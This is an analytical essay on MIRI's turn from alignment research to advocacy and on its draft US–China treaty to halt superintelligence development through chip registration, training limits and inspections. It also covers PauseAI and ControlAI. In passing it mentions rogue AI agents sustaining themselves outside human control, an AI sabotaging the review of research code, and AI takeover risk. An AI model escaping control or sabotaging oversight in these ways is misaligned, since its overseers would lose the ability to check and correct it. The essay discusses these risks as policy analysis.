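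The agent foundations team, whose subject had been MIRI's main focus from 2013 to 2017, left MIRI that same June. The change went further than the strategy MIRI had announced in January, when it said it was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team. By the end of 2025 MIRI said it had two teams, one for communications and one for governance, and still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research.

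MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors completed in July 2026, put figures on the move.

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Research fell from half of all spending to less than a quarter, while outreach rose from about a quarter to half. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000 in the year the book came out. The fall in alignment research may be steeper than the table shows, because MIRI's 2026 budget counts most of its governance work as research. If the accounts do the same, alignment received only part of the $1.76 million. The notes to the accounts still describe MIRI's work as research into the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", although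 most of the money now goes to other work.

### The work of 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty at the same time and later expanded it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents the agreement as an example of how countries could halt progress towards superintelligence.

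Late in 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board invited Aaron Scher, a researcher on MIRI's governance team, to speak about verification. The team had also joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it tried to get the rules to address misaligned AI. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

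By then, about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full-time on communications. MIRI wanted to hire more, including someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication were effective. It still needed such a person more than two and a half years after the *TIME* article, which suggests that it had chosen its messages mostly by judgement.

In the spring of 2026 MIRI published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead a global halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In September Soares argued for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), which the online magazine *Zeteo* published alongside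 an essay by a sceptic. The following month, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he said that he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 percent and had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He also said that extinction was not inevitable and that he was doing everything he could to prevent it.

Two posts on MIRI's blog that autumn suggest that its leaders thought they finally had the audience they wanted. Scher wrote one of them, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. He begins by saying that MIRI has warned about extinction from superintelligence for more than two decades, while the policy world has only recently learned of the danger. The other post, "Meeting the moment", opens by claiming that a global conversation on AI has begun. As evidence it cites Coxon's resignation, a series of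 incidents with rogue AI, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

MIRI has also started to publish short memos that answer common objections to a halt. One, updated in October, collects statements from the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to cooperate. A later memo responds to the idea that people could simply unplug a rogue AI by arguing that AI agents will probably soon be able to support themselves outside human control. These memos directly support MIRI's policy work, because a legislator who believes that China would never agree, or that unplugging a rogue AI would be enough, has no reason to support an agreement.

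### Who pays for the new strategy

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its audited spending was roughly $500,000 higher. The accounts show about $378,000 in sales and royalties from the book, which MIRI says cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in.

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. Generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 had kept it going until then. Its largest donors over the years include the funder Open Philanthropy and several people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. MIRI was unsure how many of its past supporters would pay for communications and governance. It set a target of $6 million because it expected to end the year with $10 million and wanted $16 million, or two years of reserves at its projected budget.

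About 350 people gave just over $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, as it had promised, bringing the total to about $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the best fundraiser in MIRI's history and suggests that weak cryptocurrency prices may have held it back. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155 but gave only 38 percent of the money. These figures are modest evidence that the new mission attracts new supporters and somewhat stronger evidence that many earlier supporters stayed.

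In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The fundraiser and the two gifts brought in about $16.3 million in total, enough for two years at the projected $8 million a year. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money but could now hire people instead.

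Moskovitz supplied about 60 percent of that sum. It is unknown whether his nonprofit vehicle's Anthropic shares paid for any of it. MIRI was still calling for a global halt months after receiving the money, so there is no sign that it has softened its demands as a result. The more ordinary risk is that MIRI now depends on one person for much of its financial security, and he could decide not to give again.

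Donors had little evidence of what their money would achieve. When readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pressed for a better case, a MIRI staff member replied that the organisation's past was a poor guide because it planned to try new kinds of work. The staff member suggested looking at the book, which had also been new and had gone well. The answer was honest, but donors who relied on it would be funding a strategy on the basis of one success, measured mainly by attention.

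### Objections from inside and outside

Lisa Thiergart, who considered research MIRI's comparative advantage, dissented in a footnote to the January 2024 strategy. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she wanted to hire more empirical researchers. She thought the most important missing work was technical argument for government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at the labs, whereas MIRI was planning philosophical argument for the public. She also wanted research on safety standards, because nobody knew how to regulate AI by measurable criteria in a scientifically sound way. She thought organisations independent of the labs should help work out how to do this.

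Her doubts about quick regulatory success have held up fairly well for an international halt, since no such agreement exists almost three years later. MIRI has also moved some way towards what she asked for, as its governance team writes technical papers and has officials among its readers. But MIRI spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research in 2025, so the overall balance is still the one she objected to.

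The commenter who compared alignment researchers to the physicists looking for the ether wanted more of the field's people to work on original approaches, and worried about the growing push towards policy. They thought people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. Another outside reader, responding to MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, warmly welcomed the change but asked whether people hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do policy and outreach, which need quite different skills. MIRI got some of those skills from outside contractors, who received nearly $1 million of its outreach spending in 2025. The book's sales also suggest that MIRI's two best-known researchers can write for the public, though sales are weaker evidence that they can negotiate with governments.

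One commenter also feared that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was hard, and the next few years brought apparent progress, people would stop listening to its other warnings. The commenter thought it wouldn't matter much whether the progress was real, because most people could not tell. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong about alignment, people ought to trust it less on other subjects too. A member of MIRI's staff largely agreed. He said that MIRI also used other arguments, but that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

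OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world, and a legislator who believes the claim may doubt that premise and wonder why MIRI is worried. MIRI can reply, as Yudkowsky has argued since 2022, that good behaviour in today's models does not rule out disaster later. But this reply is hard to test before the disaster, so the commenter's worry was sensible.

### Whether the change follows from MIRI's premises

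MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds such AI this decade. If these views are right and alignment could take generations, as Bourgon thinks, then more alignment research at the present pace will almost certainly come too late, but that alone doesn't show that MIRI should work on policy.

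In the two-world model, alignment research is worth e × a and halt work is worth (1 − e) × b, where e is the probability of the easy world. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI put e at 5 percent in 2021, with a at 10 and b at only 0.1 because a halt looked politically hopeless. Research was then worth 0.5 units and halt work about 0.1. If e had fallen by half and nothing else had changed, research would still have been worth more, at 0.25 against 0.1. If e had stayed at 5 percent but b had risen to 1, halt work would have been worth more, at 0.95 against 0.5.

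MIRI gave up on its main research programme in 2020 and called the situation extremely dire in 2021, but it turned to policy only after the public response of 2023 persuaded it that a halt to AI development was less hopeless than it had thought. Greater pessimism about alignment contributed to the move, but greater hope for a halt probably mattered more. A researcher who shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment but not its hope for governments has no reason to follow it into policy.

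The objection that MIRI gave up its comparative advantage is weaker if alignment theory can't produce a result in time, because being unusually good at it would then be no reason to do it. This reply doesn't apply to Thiergart's version of the objection, because the research she wanted would have supported regulation and could have been useful within a few years. Her disagreement with MIRI was therefore mainly about whom to persuade and how, which a high risk estimate doesn't determine.

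People who are much less pessimistic can agree that political will matters a great deal. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites tentative figures from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and at about 7 percent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. By those figures, each percentage point added to the chance of such an agreement lowers the risk by almost 0.4 points. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the benefit. His figures also don't measure how much a nonprofit with seven people in communications can do to bring about an agreement.

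If a halt did come, somebody would have to use the time to solve alignment, and MIRI now has few people who could. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter, so for them little is lost if theoretical work waits. Someone who thinks unaided humans could succeed in a few decades should regret the departure of the agent foundations team more, though researchers who leave can continue elsewhere. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* disagrees with MIRI on some critical points but expresses respect for its reasoning from principle, which seems a fair response to this part of the strategy too.

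The least certain step is still turning attention into an agreement. At a forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a treaty, said that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) likewise concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the published version of MIRI's draft, that the political will for it does not yet exist. The alarm of that autumn may have begun to change this, and MIRI had spent three years preparing for such an opening. But if AI remains front-page news for several more years and no major government moves closer to a halt, MIRI's estimate of b should fall again. By the rule in its strategy update, MIRI should then drop this plan, as it dropped the earlier ones.

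## An international halt and the means to verify it

Under an international halt, governments that distrust one another would each need a way to check that the others had stopped. In May 2025 two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared the strategies open to governments. The team published a draft treaty that November, and its members have worked on verification since. Their plan starts with an off switch. Governments would then register AI chips, limit training, inspect data centres, restrict research and punish breaches, and eventually decide when development could resume.

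### The off switch and the alternatives to it

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build the off switch before they are willing to halt AI development. Governments needn't agree about superintelligence to do this, because the ability to find AI chips and shut down a project would also help against terrorists who misuse AI. Barnett and Scher themselves want the off switch to lead to a halt that might last decades, and they compare that course with three others.

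Light-Touch resembles the present, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. Barnett and Scher reject it because companies would race one another, foreign states would steal their models, and openly released models would help people make biological weapons. They think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, so they doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology, which some people favor, would meet such threats. They also doubt that governments would stay out of AI development once it affected national security.

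In a US National Project, the American government would race to build superintelligence first and then use it to stop everyone else. This resembles the pivotal act Yudkowsky described in 2022, with a government as the developer. The project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid provoking a war, align a superintelligence in a hurry, and turn a technical advantage into stable control of the world. Barnett and Scher write that alignment would only "miraculously" succeed under those conditions.

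In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the United States and China would each limit their AI development because the other threatened to sabotage any project that went too far. This takes less cooperation than a treaty, but it is stable only if each country can always see what its rival is doing and act in time. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists but not a rival government. Countries that met these conditions might end up with something much like an off switch.

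| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to assume that governments have already put the halt in place. Barnett and Scher list the halt's main weakness, the difficulty of achieving it, as a drawback but don't include it in the risk ratings. By contrast, they rate the National Project high for loss of control because it might fail. The table therefore supports the claim that a working halt would be the safest of the four. Whether working for a halt is a good use of someone's time also depends on how likely governments are to agree to one, which is part of b in the two-world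 model.

### The terms of the draft agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wrote its draft agreement as fifteen articles with a commentary, and describes the numbers in it as best guesses. An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, carry out inspections and update the technical rules. The council would appoint a Director-General to lead that body for four years.

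Countries would begin by registering chips. The draft counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the processing speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would form a cluster about the size of a well-funded university lab's, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

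Each country would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. The team expects authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But it expects the smallest clusters, which are the hardest to find, to take about two years, so the deadline looks unrealistic for them.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

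The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
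| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The Technical Body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. The main limit is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, so the draft separately limits how much further people can train them.

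The limit on unregistered clusters helps enforce the limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that can legally go unregistered, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run would be very slow. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

Verification at registered facilities could combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to check that the results match. Companies could keep running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

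The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, in which a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has yet demanded one. The draft relies instead on each superpower's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom it promises asylum. A veto would look suspicious, but a government that wanted to stay in the agreement would have to decide how to respond to a suspicion it couldn't confirm.

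An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member state could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

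### A fixed limit and improving algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute limit gets weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP would have achieved at the start. To hold AI at the original level, governments would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ / gᵗ FLOP.

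*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates g at about 6, with a very wide range of 1 to 50. If g is 6, each operation becomes 216 times as effective after three years. The limit would then have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the threshold for reporting a training run. Sixteen unregistered H100s could do in about three and a half days what had taken them two years.

Other estimates are lower. The MIRI Technical Governance Team assumes a factor of 3, taken from an earlier study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5 from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, though part of the calculation relies on only two model families. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1. The table shows each rate applied for three years.

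| Yearly factor | Estimate | Limit needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, low end | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2.1 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.1 × 10²³ | 79 days |
| 3 | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 3.5 | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2.3 × 10²² | 17 days |
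| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 50 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high end | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 minutes |

Except at the very bottom of the range, a fixed limit becomes much weaker within a few years. The draft is already a year old, and at the central rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 achieves what took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the team published it.

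All these rates apply while companies train ever larger models, and a halt would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as training runs grow. It puts the remaining improvements at only about 9 percent a year. If this is right, a cap on training size would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap. This is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but the result covers only the first stage of training, and developers also improve models afterwards.

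The agreement would address this mainly by banning research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10 percent and the logarithm of efficiency grew a tenth as fast, the limit would weaken as much in 30 years as it otherwise would in three. Scher calls his figure speculative, and nobody knows whether progress falls in proportion to effort, but the example shows how much a halt of several decades depends on the research ban.

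Averages also hide sudden jumps. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The Director-General could tighten the limits immediately after a discovery like that, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

### Hidden chips and small experiments

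Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked which part of each would fail first as dangerous training came to need fewer chips. They expect the first failure to be in finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect inspectors to be able to control chips in monitored facilities, since they can always cut the power, and tracking of new chips to keep working, because so few factories make them.

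Their figures suggest this is already a serious problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do considerably better. But satellites may miss facilities that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Under the MIRI team's assumptions about speed, a hidden site of that size could complete a run a hundred times over the legal limit in about four months. It would need about one in 2,000 of the chips in Epoch's count.

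A secret site still needs builders, technicians, researchers and a supply of chips, any of which could reveal it. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock will shrink if governments effectively control new production. Whether it becomes less dangerous depends on whether the chips wear out faster than algorithms improve. At the central rate of algorithmic progress above, a project could lose five-sixths of its chips every year and still train equally capable models.

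*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide its chips under the sea, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could do this at the scale frontier training needs. Scattering chips across ordinary buildings may be more practical. A hundred sites with 15 H100s each could reach the legal limit in about eight days if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. This would clearly be illegal, because the agreement treats sites that share a task as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Slow links between sites currently make such training harder, so the draft bans research into improving it, and a single breakthrough could do the agreement a lot of damage.

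Research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The agreement would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret team would eventually need more compute to find out which of its ideas worked.

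Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, many with precedents in other fields. Inspectors could work full-time inside former AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could also reward informants, as an American financial regulator does; it has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could follow many of them. Scher also suggests having AI review research code for violations, but this requires trusting the AI not to sabotage the review, which a pessimist would hesitate to do.

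The most serious technical problem may be that AI systems could help advance superintelligence just by running, a problem that has grown since the team wrote its draft. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do this to a significant degree, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It also said that the agreement aimed to stop AI before it could automate AI research. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of that research, and perhaps all of it, when any agreement came into force. Inspectors would then have to check what registered chips were being used for, as well as whether they were training new models, and the team admits that this is much harder. Its claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient assumed that governments would adopt it in late 2025.

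### Whether the United States and China would agree

The MIRI team thinks a halt needs both the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up in a couple of years. In mid-2025 the team thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the proposed coalition to military alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if both governments see superintelligence as the threat, because a government that sees it mainly as a prize has more reason to distrust the other side's promises.

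In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

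The September announcement is a real step by the standards of the team's plan, because it covers parts of the early stages. The plan's hypothetical path to a treaty has six stages, starting with joint declarations and early information sharing, then secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits on training only in the third stage. A pessimist could reasonably raise b a little because of the announcement, but countries can hold talks about incidents during an all-out race, just as nuclear rivals kept a hotline while they built more missiles.

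A few days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. None of these commitments limits the size of a training run, and an auditor whom a company can dismiss without legal consequence is a much weaker check than a resident foreign inspector. That same week Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and he had already said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord may get companies used to outside checks, which would help with verification later, but it could also persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

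MIRI responds to the objection about political will by saying that governments often lack it until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. That has happened with other policies, and it is a good reason to have a draft ready. But MIRI doesn't estimate how often this happens, or whether political will for a halt would emerge before AI systems had made verification much harder.

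### War and concentrated power

A treaty that permits airstrikes could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent. The team replies that countries already attack weapons programmes they fear. It points to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, and to both countries' strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. It argues that clear rules make force less likely, because governments would know in advance what would provoke an attack and would have sanctions and inspections to try first.

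Clear rules would probably help among members. Under the draft, they should not retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a non-member that loses a data centre has made no such promise, and it may have nuclear weapons. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a company that trained a model at twice the limit to design better batteries could, on paper, give a foreign government grounds for an attack. The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. Barnett and Scher's "low" rating for war therefore assumes that the two rivals would use this power with restraint.

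The same two governments would control access to AI chips, and members could not sell them to non-members. The two governments would also track researchers and monitor the world's large data centres. The team concedes that officials could abuse these powers but says the present course is worse. It argues that if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history.

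That is a strong answer for readers who think alignment may succeed. It is weaker on the pessimists' own premises, because a superintelligence that nobody can align wouldn't obey those ten people either. A researcher with almost no hope can reply more simply that people can recover from an abusive treaty organisation but not from extinction. The danger of lasting oppression should still matter, particularly to anyone who puts the risk of extinction at only 10 percent.

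### Deciding when to resume

The agreement has no end date. The MIRI team suggests that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had succeeded for several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, the world had strong controls on misuse, and a single monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The team leaves the details open to debate. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

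It would be unfair to expect an exact test from people who think the science is so immature, but their own argument makes any test hard to pass. Yudkowsky holds that good results with weak systems do not establish that a method will work on the first critical try, and under a halt researchers would have only weak systems to study. If he is right, a long record of success with those systems would be poor evidence, and experts could agree and still be wrong. Researchers would need a much deeper theory, or smarter people to find one, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to raise human intelligence.

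Without an agreed test, the halt could end for bad reasons. The United States and China would both have to consent to any change to the treaty, so either could keep the formal ban in place. Either could also leave with a year's notice if it thought its economy was suffering or the other side was cheating. The team foresees leaders weighing the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

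A halt meant to last for decades also has to be very reliable. With a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, it has about a two in three chance of lasting 20 years. With a 5 percent chance, that falls to about 36 percent. The team recognises that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, so a halt that collapsed early would not necessarily have been useless.

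### Distrusting institutions while relying on a treaty

Pessimists want governments to carry out one of the most demanding treaties ever proposed, even though they say governments and companies are handling AI recklessly. Christiano's doubts about coordination apply to this plan.

Pessimists argue that stopping AI requires much less of institutions than making it safe. The MIRI team says that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A regulator that licenses superintelligence has to judge whether a system is safe, and diligence won't help if the science for that doesn't exist. To enforce a halt, inspectors have to count chips and check whether they are switched on. Governments have done comparable work. More than 700 declared nuclear facilities are under international monitoring, and American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds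 of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty.

Companies and governments also face different incentives. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but a government in an enforced agreement knows that its rivals have stopped too. Leaders who believe that anyone's superintelligence would kill them also have a personal interest in keeping the agreement. On this view, the same reasoning supports both the distrust and the treaty, because institutions behave badly when each one is rewarded for racing, and the treaty would remove that reward.

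I think that is too strong as a complete defence, because the nuclear record also shows how such treaties fail.

The team acknowledges that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will succeed. The world has survived that proliferation, but the team says that a superintelligence must not appear even once, so the team's proposed treaty would have to do better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty it is modeled on.

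Pessimists can reply that a breach would not lead straight to disaster, because a cheating country would still have to gather chips, make progress with few researchers and avoid discovery until it finished. They can also repeat MIRI's point from 2024 that a plan can be unlikely to work and still be better than the others. Both replies are reasonable, and together they make it coherent to expect governments to do badly at most things and still think that counting chips is the task they are least likely to fail at.

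The answer works less well for the later stages of the plan. The Technical Body would have to decide which training techniques are safe enough to allow, which research to ban and how far to lower the limits after a discovery. Eventually the United States and China would have to judge whether somebody had solved alignment, under commercial and military pressure to say yes. Pessimists do not trust regulators to make that judgement today. A halt would give governments more time to learn how to make it, but would not guarantee that they learned.

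## Campaigns and laws for a pause or ban

The United States and China won't sign anything like MIRI's draft treaty unless their leaders want one, so campaigners are trying to make democratic leaders want it. They expect organised citizens to make it politically risky to ignore AI, legislators to respond with a national law, and that law to make a treaty easier to reach. A government that has banned superintelligence at home has already accepted many of the restrictions a treaty would impose, so it has a strong reason to want its rivals to accept them too. It would also have working inspectors and tested legal definitions to bring to the talks.

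The campaigners' strategy can fail at every step. Worried people may do nothing, and a legislator may sign a statement but never vote for a law. One country's law may let another country take the lead. The strategy is also poorly suited to China, where campaigners can't threaten anyone with losing an election and can influence the government only through what other governments do.

### Protest, lobbying, disobedience and open letters

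PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers and legal protests. Its British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In February 2026 the chapter helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, and it calls this the largest protest ever about AI risks. It also got more than 60 British politicians to sign a letter criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The UK's AI Security Institute had not received early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google gave it early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

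The chapter hopes to become either a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers or a mass movement that can bring a million people to Westminster after an AI disaster. It reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, going from 300 marchers to a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, until the end of 2032. Someone who expects superintelligence before then can't rely on steady growth, and in the chapter's own scenario a disaster speeds it up.

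The lobbying nonprofit ControlAI briefs politicians one at a time and asks each to sign a public statement. According to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 British parliamentarians had signed by May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three staff. About 48 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

| Campaign | Aim | Politicians signed up | Time | Per year (calculated) |
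|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature law | 246 | about 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | opposition to climate policy | about 50 | about 3 years | 17 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

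lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and discloses the conflict of interest. The figures do support the claim that ControlAI recruits quickly with few people. But the Big Ask is the most useful comparison, because it ended in a law that was the first of its kind in the world, the Climate Change Act of 2008. It had signatures from 64 percent of MPs, though only on a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. About 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI's signatories include roughly 46 MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the Lords or in devolved legislatures.

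The statement these politicians signed calls for binding regulation but doesn't mention a ban. This was part of ControlAI's plan, which *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) describes as raising awareness and building a coalition first, then making the case for prohibition. The plan seems to have worked fairly well, since more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking the prime minister to support a ban. Ministers are harder to reach. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with ministers about AI, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530.

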